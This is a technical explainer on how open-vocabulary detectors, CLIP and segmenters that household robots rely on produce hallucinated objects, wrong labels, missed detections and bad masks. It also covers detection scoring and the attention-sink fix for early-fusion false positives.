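# Hallucinated objects, wrong categories and missed detections in the vision models AI agents use

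## How these vision models work and the ways they go wrong

Many AI agents that act in the physical world, especially household robots, rely on a separate vision model, called the perception module, to interpret camera images. It returns labels, boxes or pixel outlines, and a planner, now often a large language model, uses these to decide what to do. Most perception modules draw on CLIP, which scores how well a name fits a picture; an open-vocabulary detector, which draws boxes around objects named in a text prompt, including kinds it wasn't explicitly trained to detect; or a promptable segmenter, which traces an object's outline. These models sometimes report objects that aren't there, give objects the wrong name, miss objects in plain view, or draw outlines that don't fit, and they return these errors in the same format as correct results.

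### One request, from camera to planner

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "bring me the tomato". The planner breaks this into steps (find a tomato, go to it, grasp it, carry it back). For the first step, it sends the perception module the latest camera frame and a prompt, the word "tomato". The module returns a list of detections, which may be empty. Each detection has a box in pixel coordinates, a label and a confidence score. Software then discards every detection that scores below a confidence threshold, which the robot's builders chose in advance, and the planner reads the rest, typically as a few words of text.

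Very little of the detector's output reaches the next stage. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models cope with faulty software tools, gives an example from a simulated household robot. The detector gave a counter top 63.31 points out of 100, a dining table 47.09, an apple 3.09 and a knife 0.55. The threshold was 60, so only the counter top got through.

Their paper opens with an example close to the tomato request, in which the detector labels a tomato as an apple and the planner uses that label. If the request were "bring me the tomato", the planner would have no tomato on its list, and the robot would go to search another room even though the tomato was in front of it. If the user had asked for an apple, the robot would have brought the tomato.

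A detector that mistakes a tomato for an apple still returns a well-formed list of objects. Sun and colleagues call this a silent error, a wrong output with no error message or other warning. By contrast, if a language model types "15 x 58" into a calculator that expects an asterisk, it gets an error message and can try again.

### CLIP: scoring names against a picture

Many later vision models build on CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and CLIP's arithmetic explains many of their errors. CLIP has two networks: an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector $\mathbf{v}$, and a text encoder that turns a phrase into a vector $\mathbf{t}$ with the same number of dimensions. Training on a huge collection of captioned images pushed the vectors for each image and its caption to point in similar directions.

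To classify a picture, a programmer writes down a list of candidate names, puts each one into a template such as "a photo of a tomato", and encodes the result. (With several templates per name, the usual practice is to average the vectors.) Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, give the score of each name as a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, times a scale factor $s$. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

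$$p(c) = \frac{\exp\big(s\,\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_c)\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(s\,\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_{c'})\big)}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|}$$

The sum runs over every name on the list. CLIP learns the scale $s$ during training and caps it at 100. Many authors instead use its inverse, the temperature, so a scale of 100 is a temperature of 0.01.

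Suppose a picture of a tomato has a cosine of 0.27 with "tomato", 0.25 with "apple" and 0.20 with "mug". Multiplying these by the scale of 100 and applying the softmax gives probabilities of 88% for "tomato", 12% for "apple" and less than 0.1% for "mug". A cosine gap of only 0.02 therefore makes "tomato" more than seven times as probable as "apple".

If we delete "tomato" from the list and keep the same picture, the cosines for "apple" and "mug" don't change, but the softmax now splits all the probability between them, and "apple" rises from 12% to over 99%. The formula has no option for "none of these", so a high CLIP probability means only that a name scored higher than the others on the list, and the name can still be wrong.

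### Detectors: where the text comes in

CLIP matches a name to a whole image, but a robot arm needs the object's location. An open-vocabulary detector therefore has to find regions that might be objects and then compare each one with the text prompt. The main design choice is when the detector starts using the prompt.

In a late-interaction design, the image and the text go through separate encoders and meet only at the end, in a similarity score much like CLIP's. OWL-ViT is a clean example. In the account that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation*, give of it, its builders took an image encoder of the CLIP type, modified it, and fine-tuned the whole model on images with annotated boxes. Its successor OWLv2 keeps the plan and enlarges the training data by self-training: an existing detector draws boxes on a very large set of image-text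 pairs from the web, and the new model learns from those boxes. (Presumably it also learns some of the old detector's mistakes.)

Early fusion mixes image and text features inside the network, before it predicts any boxes. GLIP started this approach by recasting detection as a matching problem, in which the network learns to align each region of the image with the word that describes it. The prompt is a single string that lists all the candidate categories. Grounding DINO goes further and mixes the features at three stages: encoding the image and text, selecting candidate regions, and final decoding. The mixing usually works by cross-attention, in which each image patch takes in a weighted blend of the prompt's word features, and the words take in image features.

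One reason to mix image and text early is that a prompt may describe a relation between things, such as "the tomato left of the sink". In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) argue that a model which only compares finished vectors handles such prompts badly. The drawback is that the image features then depend on the prompt. In late interaction, a tomato's features are the same whether the prompt was "tomato" or "tractor". In early fusion, the patches take in some information from the prompt's words even when no word fits, which is how a prompt for an absent object can produce a confident box. This dependence also makes an early-fusion detector's results vary a good deal with the order and number of classes in the prompt.

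The two designs are not as distinct as their names suggest. Ruis and colleagues group YOLO-World, a fast detector for real-time use, and OV-DINO with the late-interaction models. But Feng and colleagues describe YOLO-World as injecting text information into its image features, and list better fusion between image regions and text among OV-DINO's contributions. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with a definition under which the features never mix. The two models do behave like the rest of the late-interaction group. When Ruis and colleagues tested them with prompts for absent objects, they held up about as well as detectors that take no text input. It seems safest to read "late interaction" here as a label for how much mixing happens and how much harm it does.

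### Segmenters: from a box to an outline

A box around a tomato also contains a fair amount of worktop, so a gripper does better with the tomato's shape. A promptable segmenter takes an image and a prompt showing what to outline (a click, a box, or in newer models a phrase) and returns a mask, which marks whether each pixel belongs to the object. The best-known one, Meta's Segment Anything, appeared in 2023. It doesn't name the objects it outlines, so many robot systems use two models. A detector finds a box for "tomato", and the segmenter outlines whatever is inside it. If the detector mistakenly puts the box on an apple, the segmenter outlines the apple accurately and doesn't correct the mistake.

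Another approach gives every pixel its own CLIP-like vector and compares each one with the text. *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (Najibi, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the points of a lidar scan, the cloud of laser distance readings that many self-driving cars use. The detector first draws unnamed boxes, then gives each point the category whose text vector is closest by cosine similarity. Each box takes the most common category among the points inside it. Because finding and naming objects are separate steps, either can fail on its own. In one failure case, the points of a tram correctly matched the query "tram", but the detector drew no box around them. The paper suggests this is probably because objects that large are rare in the training data.

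### How to score a detection

To count errors, a researcher needs a rule for when a box is right. The rule compares the predicted box with one that a human annotator drew, the ground truth, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. The usual threshold for a correct detection is 0.5, which allows large errors in position. If a square box is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the overlap is two thirds of the square and the combined area is four thirds, so the IoU is exactly 0.5. A gripper that aimed at the middle of the shifted box would miss the middle of the tomato by a third of the box's width. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolbox for sorting detectors' errors,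 points out that the importance of position depends on the task. In a tumour scan, detecting the tumour matters most and a doctor can correct the position by hand, whereas in robotic grasping even a slight misplacement can spoil the grip.

Scoring then runs as follows. Each annotated object can match at most one detection, which must carry the right class and an IoU above the pass mark. If several qualify, the one with the greatest overlap becomes the true positive and the rest count as false positives. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold $c$:

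$$\text{precision}(c) = \frac{T(c)}{T(c)+F(c)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{recall}(c) = \frac{T(c)}{N}$$

Here $T(c)$ and $F(c)$ count the true and false positives that score at least $c$, and $N$ is the number of annotated objects of the class.

Suppose a model makes five "tomato" detections on a test set containing four tomatoes. The detections scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are correct, and the ones scoring 0.6 and 0.3 are wrong. With the threshold at 0.7, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. At 0.4, both are 75%. At 0.2, precision falls to 60% and recall stays at 75%, because the model didn't produce a box for the fourth tomato at any score.

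Average precision (AP) summarizes precision and recall in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Before the area is measured, the curve is smoothed by raising each dip in precision to the best value at any higher recall. In the tomato example, the smoothed precision is 1 over half the recall axis and 0.75 over another quarter, so AP is about 0.69. Benchmarks average AP over all classes, and the widely used COCO benchmark also averages it over ten IoU pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95.

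The wrong detection at 0.3 does not lower AP because it ranks after the last correct one, and a hundred more like it would not lower AP either. But AP sums over all thresholds, while a robot runs at only one, and a robot with its threshold at 0.2 would accept all of these wrong detections.

### Four errors

With "tomato" as the prompt, the perception module can go wrong in these ways.

The model can return a hallucinated object, which is a detection of an object that was named in the prompt but isn't in the image. For example, it might return a box labeled "tomato" for an image of a kitchen with no tomato in it.

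It can give a wrong category, a detection that sits on a real object but gives it the wrong name.

A missed detection is a visible object that was named in the prompt but is missing from the output. The detector may have overlooked the object altogether, or found it and given it a low score, as Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai noted in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012). The planner receives no box in either case, because the threshold removes low-scoring ones. An engineer can recover a tomato that scored 0.3 by lowering the threshold, but not one that never got a box.

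The last type of error is a bad mask, a pixel outline that leaves out part of the object or includes something else. For example, the mask for a tomato might also include the bowl it is in.

Multimodal language models sometimes mention absent objects when they describe a picture, and this is also called hallucination. The language model produces the object's name itself, as the next plausible word, whereas a detector receives the name in its prompt and errs by locating the object in an image that doesn't contain it.

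All four appear, under slightly different names, in the taxonomy of tool failures that Sun and colleagues put together. They start from a condition: a tool's output is accurate if its input is accurate, its context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself predicts correctly. Each part of the condition can fail, so each kind of tool gets three columns. These are the rows that matter most for a robot that fetches things:

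| Capability | Failure in the tool's input | Failure of the tool itself | Failure of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception (CLIP, segmentation, object detectors) | Camera noise; poor lighting | Unknown object; detection failure; hallucination; wrong categories; bad segmentation mask | none listed |
| Text recognition | Blurry or noisy image | Parsing mistakes | none listed |
| Task planning (language model) | Prompt includes non-existent objects because of earlier perception errors | Unsupported actions or objects in the plan; incorrect steps | Invalid plan because part of the scene is hidden, e.g. in a closed cupboard |
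| Manipulation | none listed | Grip failure | none listed |

The planning row shows how an error passes from one component to the next. When the detector hallucinates a tomato, the error is a failure of the tool itself. Once the detection reaches the planner, the same error is a failure of input, and the planner may work flawlessly but still produce a plan that relies on a tomato that does not exist.

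In the visual perception row, camera noise and poor lighting are in a separate column from hallucination and the other errors because they are sources of failure. Each source leads to one of the errors in the next column. In a dark image, for example, the detector may miss a tomato or label it an apple. The "unknown object" entry makes most sense for a detector with a fixed list of categories, like the one in the household experiment of Sun and colleagues. Such a detector can only miss an object outside its list or give it the name of something on the list. An open-vocabulary detector has no such list, and an object it cannot recognise results in one of the other errors.

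The taxonomy also lists what can go wrong without giving frequencies, and even the paper itself uses the terms inconsistently. Its table separates "hallucination" from "wrong categories", but its prompt for a language model that checks a detector's output warns against "hallucinating" objects that are not in the scene and gives the example of mixing up apple and tomato, which looks like a wrong category. The hard cases below show that this inconsistency is not really carelessness.

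### The older way to sort false detections

Long before detectors accepted text prompts, Hoiem and colleagues sorted the false positives of detectors for twenty fixed categories by what each box overlapped. They classed an error as poor localisation if the box overlapped an object of the right category by between 0.1 and 0.5, or duplicated a correct box. If the box overlapped an object of another labelled category by at least 0.1, they classed the error as confusion with another object. They classed all other false positives as confusion with background. They also divided confusion with other objects into similar objects (one vehicle for another, one animal for another) and dissimilar ones. Some of the dissimilar confusions had a visual explanation, as with a bottle detector that kept finding people, whose outlines resemble bottles.

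At the time, confusion with background seemed a minor problem. Among the most confident false positives for animals, confusion with background made up 22% with one detector and 9% with the other, while confusion with similar animals made up 51% and 63%. Nobody uses these detectors now, so the percentages don't describe current models, but they help explain why researchers who had carefully counted errors for years were slow to worry about hallucinated objects.

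Bolya and colleagues refined the split into six types, and added missed objects to what had been a list of false positives only:

| Type | Overlap with annotated objects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | At least 0.5 with an object of the wrong class | "Apple" box squarely on a tomato |
| Localisation | 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the right class | "Tomato" box half a width off the tomato |
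| Classification and localisation | 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the wrong class | "Apple" box half a width off a tomato |
| Duplicate | At least 0.5 with the right class, but a higher-scoring box already matched it | Second "tomato" box on one tomato |
| Background | At most 0.1 with every object | "Tomato" box on bare worktop |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for | Tomato without any box |

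The last row is qualified because one mistake often causes two errors. If a detector labels a tomato "apple", it has reported a false apple and missed a tomato. TIDE counts both as a single classification error to avoid double counting, but a robot looking for the tomato still comes back without it.

To measure how much each type of error matters, rather than how often it occurs, Bolya and colleagues repair one type at a time and record how far AP rises. The analysis tool that came with COCO instead repaired the types cumulatively, which is misleading because the order affects how much each repair appears to help. False positives are in the denominator of precision, so removing some raises precision more when few are left than at the start. COCO's tool repaired background errors second to last, which made them look very important. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of background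 and classification errors, using the same detections, most of that apparent importance disappeared.

The scheme is still in use. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) applies all six types, with the same 0.5 and 0.1 limits, to models newer than the scheme. Najibi and colleagues used the 2012 version to analyze their lidar detector, with a pass mark of 0.4. For moving objects, badly placed boxes limited performance most. When the test also included parked cars and people standing still, the share of naming errors rose noticeably.

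### Hard cases

All these schemes depend on someone knowing what is in the picture and its right name. That assumption is nearly true with twenty fixed categories but often false with free text.

If a robot is given the prompt "car" and returns a box around a truck, a benchmark with separate labels for cars and trucks would count this as a wrong category. Najibi and colleagues would count it as a correct detection, because their evaluation pools "car", "truck", "bus", "ambulance" and several other queries into a single vehicle class. Both counts are valid, because each test set sets how finely objects are divided into categories, and an error rate is only meaningful relative to that choice. Their "truck" query also matched a crane, which they attribute to cranes and construction trucks looking alike and appearing in the same places. People might disagree about whether a crane on wheels is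 a kind of truck.

What the agent is trying to do offers another way to settle such cases. Sun and colleagues propose to count an output $o$ as critically wrong only if its distance $d$ from the ideal output $o^*$ exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$, beyond which the error lowers the score $s$ that the final result $\hat{y}$ earns on the task:

$$d(o,o^*) > \epsilon \;\implies\; s(\hat{y}\mid o) < s(\hat{y}\mid o^*)$$

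Labeling a truck as a "car" is acceptable for a robot that only has to keep out of the way of traffic, but not for one that has to load shopping into the family car. I find judging labels by the task more sensible than using any fixed list of names. The obvious drawback is that the same detector has a different error rate on the same image for every task.

Ambiguous prompts cause a different kind of problem. If a detector returns a plush mouse for the prompt "mouse", the detection is right if the user meant the toy but useless if they meant a computer mouse. The detector had only the word, which covers both. This problem belongs in the input column of the taxonomy, where Sun and colleagues list the ambiguous query as a failure of search tools. *OK-Robot* (2024), which describes a robot that fetches objects in people's homes, lists ambiguous queries that retrieve the wrong object among the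 major causes of failure, and suggests that the robot should ask the user what they meant.

The hardest case for the definitions is a doll that the detector reports as a cup. The box sits on a real object and gives it the wrong name, which makes it a wrong category. It may also be a detection of a cup in an image without a cup, which makes it a hallucinated object. Both definitions fit, and a convention has to decide between them. A workable one looks at the prompts and at the rest of the image:

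| Prompts | In the image | A "cup" box on the doll counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" | A doll, no cup | Hallucinated object |
| "cup", "doll" | A doll, no cup | Wrong category |
| "cup" | A doll and a cup | Wrong category |

A detector might label a doll "cup" in three different situations. If "cup" is the only prompt and no cup is in view, the detector should return an empty list, so returning any box is an error. If "doll" is also a prompt, the detector had the right name available but used the wrong one. If there is a real cup elsewhere in the picture, the detector put the name on the wrong object. The box on the doll and the robot's next move are the same in all three cases.

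The annotations matter as much as the prompts. When a detector mislabels a doll, TIDE counts the error as a classification error if the annotators drew a box around the doll. If dolls were not on their list, TIDE counts the same error as a background error, because Hoiem and colleagues and their successors treat anything unlabeled as background. Background errors in these statistics can therefore include boxes around real objects as well as boxes around blank walls.

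Changing the prompts can also change whether the error happens. Ruis and colleagues show Grounding DINO a picture of a golden retriever with the prompt "tractor", and it draws a confident "tractor" box on the dog. Adding the name of something in the picture, even "grass", usually makes the tractor box disappear, but adding more absent objects does not help. So a developer who tests a detector with a long list of names, some of them bound to be present, may never see an error that appears once the robot searches for one object at a time.

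An error in a real robot's log shows how these categories can overlap. *CLIP-Fields* (2022) describes a robot memory that combines a detector, CLIP and a text encoder to find things in a room by name. In a laboratory kitchen, the robot found the sink, the coffee machine and even "the fridghe", which was misspelled on purpose. When asked for the toaster oven, it went to the microwave. Judging by the log's wording, the kitchen had a toaster oven, which would make this both a wrong category and a missed detection. If the kitchen had no toaster oven, the same error would be a hallucinated object.

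This ambiguity also affects published error rates. Ruis and colleagues prompt for one class at a time and count every detection of an absent class as a false positive on a background image. That count includes both the tractor detected on the golden retriever and a Labrador reported as a Cocker Spaniel, which most people would call getting the breed wrong.

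## Why detectors report objects that are not there

The golden retriever with a high-confidence "tractor" box comes from a paper that Ruis and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Grounding DINO users had complained about such boxes for years. In 2023 one opened an issue titled "Many false positives" on the model's code page, and some users began checking each box with CLIP before relying on it. Researchers had published very little on the subject. Ruis and colleagues measured how often detectors return boxes for absent objects, traced the problem to the layers that mix text into the image, and tested a remedy that needs few resources.

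### How the usual benchmarks hide the fault

A benchmark can catch a detector reporting absent objects only if some of its images contain none of the prompted objects. COCO and LVIS, the two standard test sets, have almost no such images, because nearly every photograph in them contains at least one annotated object. Common training software discards the few that don't. The usual way of prompting also helps the detector avoid the error. For detection tests, *Grounding DINO* (2023) joins all the category names into one string. The prompt for a picture of a dog on a lawn therefore includes "dog", and one correct name is usually enough to stop the detector from reporting a tractor that isn't there.

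LVIS has 1,203 categories, too many to fit in one text prompt. *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grounding DINO needs 31 separate passes per image when it takes the names 40 at a time. Many of those batches probably name nothing in the picture, so false boxes should appear in ordinary LVIS tests too, but the tests miss many of them because the labels are incomplete. Annotators could not check every category on every photograph, so for each image they labelled some categories that they found and confirmed that certain others were absent. If the detector draws a false box for a category on neither list, no label shows that the box is wrong.

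Ruis and colleagues built their test on the confirmed-absent lists. They took the images of LVIS MiniVal, a smaller standard validation set, and prompted each detector with one class at a time, going through the present classes and the confirmed-absent ones. The boxes for present classes give AP as usual. Every box for an absent class is a mistake, and the average number of such boxes per absent prompt is the background false positive rate. If $F_{\text{abs}}(c)$ counts the boxes for absent classes that score at least $c$, and $M$ is the number of absent prompts, the rate is

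$$R(c) = \frac{F_{\text{abs}}(c)}{M}$$

The word "rate" is a little misleading, because the number can exceed one. Ruis and colleagues explain a rate of 0.75 as a false detection on 75% of the images that lack the object. That is right only if the detector never draws more than one false box on the same image, and several of their detectors sometimes draw more than one.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers the rate at which a detector reports absent objects, but it also removes correct detections. One way to measure both effects with a single number is to raise the threshold until that rate falls to a chosen value $r$, discard detections of present objects with scores below the new threshold, and compute average precision (AP) from the remaining detections.

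Suppose a test has 100 absent prompts and the chosen rate is 0.05. At most five false boxes may remain, so if the sixth-highest false box scored 0.61, the threshold must be just above 0.61. The tomato detector from the scoring example had correct detections at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.3, for an AP of 0.69. The new threshold keeps only the top two detections, which correctly find two of the four tomatoes, so AP falls to 0.50. If a rate of 0.01 raised the threshold to 0.85, only one detection would remain and AP would be 0.25.

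A detector therefore loses heavily if its boxes for absent objects score as high as its boxes for real ones.

### How far accuracy falls

LLMDet, a detector trained with help from a large language model, was among the strongest openly available models when Ruis and colleagues ran their tests. Its mid-sized version, LLMDet Swin-B, has an average precision (AP) of 0.466 on LVIS MiniVal. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, it also returns an average of 2.4 false boxes when prompted for an object that is not in the image.

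These are the AP figures with no limit on false boxes and at three fixed rates (Swin-T, Swin-B and Swin-L are image encoders of increasing size):

| Detector | Design | No limit | Rate 0.25 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmDet-Turbo | Early fusion | 0.228 | 0.127 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| GLIP Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.333 | 0.257 | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.211 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
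| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.407 | 0.257 | 0.148 | 0.076 |
| LLMDet Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.464 | 0.258 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | Early fusion | 0.466 | 0.218 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| LLMDet Swin-L | Early fusion | 0.488 | 0.340 | 0.218 | 0.113 |
| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.189 |
| OV-DINO Swin-T | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.274 |

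With a limit of one false box per hundred prompts for absent objects, Grounding DINO's AP falls from 0.396 to 0.037, a loss of over 90%. OV-DINO's AP falls from 0.349 to 0.274, a loss of about a fifth. The two late-interaction models also move into the top two places. LLMDet Swin-L has the highest AP when false boxes are not counted, but less than half of OV-DINO's AP at the strictest limit.

The table lists only two late-interaction models, and they differ from the others in training data as well as design, so it can't prove that fusion is the cause. The early-fusion models also vary widely. GLIP, the oldest of the group, keeps 35% of its AP at the strictest rate, while the small LLMDet keeps about 10%.

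### How an absent word gets into the image features

The explanation that Ruis and colleagues give starts in the fusion layer, where the detector mixes the prompt into the image. By this stage the image is a grid of patches, each with its own feature vector, and the prompt is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a vector too. For patch $i$ and token $j$, the layer computes a match score $a_{ij}$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the patch's vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ then takes in a blend of the tokens' vectors $\mathbf{u}_j$ in those proportions:

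$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(a_{ik})}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{x}_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

The weights for each patch add up to one, however bad the matches are. If "tractor" is the only token, the fraction has the same number above and below the line, and the weight is exactly 1. A patch of dog fur with a match score of −3 takes in as much "tractor" as a patch of real tractor with a score of 4. The layer did compute that fur is a poor match for "tractor", and the softmax threw that information away. (Real detectors run many such calculations in parallel, and their prompts usually contain at least a full stop besides the name, so the actual weights are less extreme.)

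Later layers propose boxes around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class. The dog is large and obvious, so it gets a box. The features inside that box are now a mixture of dog and "tractor". The scoring head at the end of the network compares them with the text "tractor" and returns a high score because they already contain much of the same information.

Adding a name that fits something in the picture changes the weights. If the prompt is "tractor" and "grass", a patch of lawn that scores 3 for "grass" and −3 for "tractor" now takes in over 99% "grass". A patch of fur matches neither word, so it might score −2.5 for "grass" and −3 for "tractor", and it would then take in 62% "grass" and 38% "tractor".

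That 38% is still a lot, and it isn't obvious why the tractor box should disappear. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a later stage sets confidence by the relative amounts of each class across the image. The diluted "tractor" in the fur is weak compared with the "grass" in the lawn patches, so it gets low confidence. A false box remains if the extra names also refer to objects that aren't in the image. With "tractor", "submarine" and "parakeet" in the prompt, a patch of fur might take in a third of each, but no patch has a strong concentration of a name that fits. One of the three names then scores highest and gets the box.

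This is consistent with the reported training data, in which every image contained at least one of the named objects. The network therefore only had to score the absent names below the present one. It was never trained on an image in which all the names were wrong.

### How well the evidence supports this account

The accuracy measurements are solid for the models in the table, but the attention maps are weaker evidence. They come from the first fusion layer of one model, LLMDet, and show the weights between a single picture, that of the golden retriever, and various prompts. When the prompt is only "tractor", nearly all the image features put their weight on that word, as the account predicts.

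Experiments that changed attention are more persuasive. When Ruis and colleagues switched off or smoothed the attention heads (the parallel calculations inside the layer) that responded most to absent classes, accuracy at low false positive rates improved, but detection of real objects got worse. They also added neutral tokens on the image and text sides, and concluded that most of the problem comes from image patches taking in text rather than text taking in image features.

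The paper presents its claim about relative amounts as a hypothesis, and one of its side experiments supports it. Pasting a small picture of a tractor into the margin of the dog photograph gave the detector a real tractor to find, and the false box on the dog disappeared. If "tractor" is the only word in the prompt, the patches of fur still have no other word to take in, so the rule that weights add up to one can't explain the improvement by itself. A later stage that compares each region with the best match in the image would explain it. The method failed for small or hard-to-see objects, and it needs a sample picture of everything a user might ask for.

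The paper's wording about the cause also varies. The abstract calls the fusion layers the "root cause", but the body says the issue "likely stems from" the attention operation. A short summary on Burghouts's website, *Fantastic Tractor Dogs and how not to find them*, says the work "shows why". The body's more cautious wording matches the evidence best.

The object named in the prompt seems to make almost no difference to how many false boxes a detector draws. Ruis and colleagues split the LVIS categories into the 57 that also appear in COCO, as a stand-in for common objects, and the other 1,146. Both groups averaged 2.3 false boxes per class per image. Prompts that are whole phrases also produce false boxes.

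The content of the image matters somewhat more. The number of false boxes per prompt for an absent object rose with the number of objects covering at least 64 by 64 pixels, with a correlation of 0.34. This accounts for only about 12% of the variation, but the true link may be stronger because LVIS leaves many large objects unlabelled. Ruis and colleagues think the detector first puts boxes around whatever objects it finds, then assigns the absent object's name to some of them more or less at random. If so, a robot would make more false detections in a cluttered kitchen than in an empty corridor.

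### Attention sinks

If detectors report absent objects because every patch has to attend to some word in the prompt, one remedy is to add words that mean nothing. Ruis and colleagues add a few neutral tokens, called attention sinks, to the end of the prompt. The name comes from work on language models, in which certain tokens absorb surplus attention. The detector treats the sinks as additional class names, and software discards any box labeled with one. The change takes a few lines of code and no retraining.

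This could work because sinks compete with labels for shares of the softmax. Suppose "tractor" is the only label, and a patch of dog fur has a match score of −3 with it and 0 with each sink. One sink cuts the share for "tractor" from 100% to under 5%, and eight sinks cut it to 0.6%. For a patch of real tractor with a score of 4, the share is still 87% with eight sinks. But for a tractor half hidden behind a barn, with a score of 1, it is only 25%, so the method can also suppress real but faint objects.

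A good sink has to match any patch better than an absent word does and worse than a correct one. No single choice worked for every model:

- The original Grounding DINO did best with random vectors.
- GLIP and MM-Grounding DINO did best with the average of all the word vectors in the vocabulary.
- LLMDet needed a short string of brackets and parentheses, possibly because its training with a language model left it less tolerant of tokens that don't look like text.

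A developer can use a small labelled sample to choose between the options. Results on 64 images from VOC, an older test set with 20 categories, predicted results on LVIS well. For the small LLMDet model, the gains flattened after about eight sinks and peaked at around 24.

With sinks in the prompt, AP changes as follows (the change from the model without sinks is in brackets):

| Detector with sinks | No limit | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
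|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP Swin-T | 0.302 (−0.031) | 0.229 (+0.049) | 0.166 (+0.050) |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.359 (−0.037) | 0.152 (+0.054) | 0.073 (+0.036) |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.426 (+0.019) | 0.306 (+0.158) | 0.214 (+0.138) |
| LLMDet Swin-T | 0.448 (−0.016) | 0.326 (+0.186) | 0.223 (+0.178) |
| LLMDet Swin-B | 0.499 (+0.033) | 0.349 (+0.224) | 0.222 (+0.175) |
| LLMDet Swin-L | 0.502 (+0.014) | 0.318 (+0.100) | 0.182 (+0.069) |

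LLMDet Swin-T gains the most, rising from 0.045 to 0.223 at a rate of 0.01. Ruis and colleagues report a more than fivefold gain for some models in the abstract on the conference page, but the rounded figures give slightly under five. The improvement for LLMDet and MM-Grounding DINO is large and takes very little work.

Sinks double Grounding DINO's AP at the strictest rate, but only to 0.073, about a quarter of OV-DINO's AP without sinks. Ruis and colleagues write that sinks remove almost all background false positives, but this describes LLMDet much better than Grounding DINO.

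Sinks also lower Grounding DINO's ordinary AP by 0.037, the largest drop on LVIS. This is mainly because correct detections with low scores fall below the threshold. In one street scene, LLMDet no longer detects one of several bicycles. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about COCO images that Ruis and colleagues turned into a detection test, the small LLMDet has a larger drop, from 0.590 to 0.519.

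With sinks, LLMDet's remaining false boxes typically label an object as a similar one, such as an ordinary pumpkin as a jack-o'-lantern. Late-interaction models also make this kind of error. Without sinks, LLMDet makes stranger errors, such as labeling a pair of skis "parakeet".

Ruis and colleagues treat the sinks as a way to redirect attention, but the sinks could also remove false boxes without changing the features inside the network. Because the sinks count as class names, a box that would otherwise be labeled "tractor" can be labeled as a sink instead, and software then discards it. The attention maps show weight moving from "tractor" to the sinks, so redirection accounts for at least part of the effect. Testing the detector with the sinks hidden from the fusion layers but kept as labels would show how large that part is.

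### Outside checks and other explanations

No other group seems to have repeated the LVIS experiment, but two teams that built early-fusion detectors independently ran into the same problem. Both published before Ruis and colleagues.

*Grounding DINO 1.5* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the report on a successor to Grounding DINO, compares models trained with early fusion and with late fusion. The early-fusion models tended to find more of the objects and place boxes more precisely, but they also predicted objects that weren't in the image. The late-fusion models did this less but missed more objects. The comparison is short and gives no figures, but it comes from developers who trained both designs and kept early fusion, so they had no motive to exaggerate its faults.

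Guan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Text-guided Visual Prompt DINO for Generic Segmentation*, report "severe hallucinations" after they added early fusion to a model that accepts both text and example objects as prompts. Their diagnosis is nearly identical: cross-attention rebuilds each feature from the most similar candidates even when all of them are very dissimilar. They added a learned background token $B$ to the candidates, which amounts to a sink that the model trains with from the start:

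$$\text{GatedAttn}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K,B]}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)[V,B]$$

Here $Q$ holds the features to be updated, $K$ and $V$ hold the candidates, and $d_k$ is the dimension of their vectors. Guan and colleagues say the token suppresses hallucination, but their tests measure early fusion as a whole and don't isolate the token's effect or count false boxes. The paper therefore supports its explanation of hallucination better than it supports the token as a remedy.

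*LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026), a benchmark on how wording affects detectors, comes closest to an independent measurement. Thakur and Singhal queried 30 classes by their standard names on COCO images. When they asked only for classes that were present, the early-fusion model Grounding DINO reached an AP of 83.3 out of 100 (at an IoU of 0.5) and the late-interaction model OWL-ViT reached 62.3. When they asked for every class on every image, the scores fell to 59.0 and 50.1, drops of about 24 and 12 points. The difference is in the same direction as Ruis and colleagues found, but Grounding DINO's score did not collapse and stayed above OWL-ViT's.

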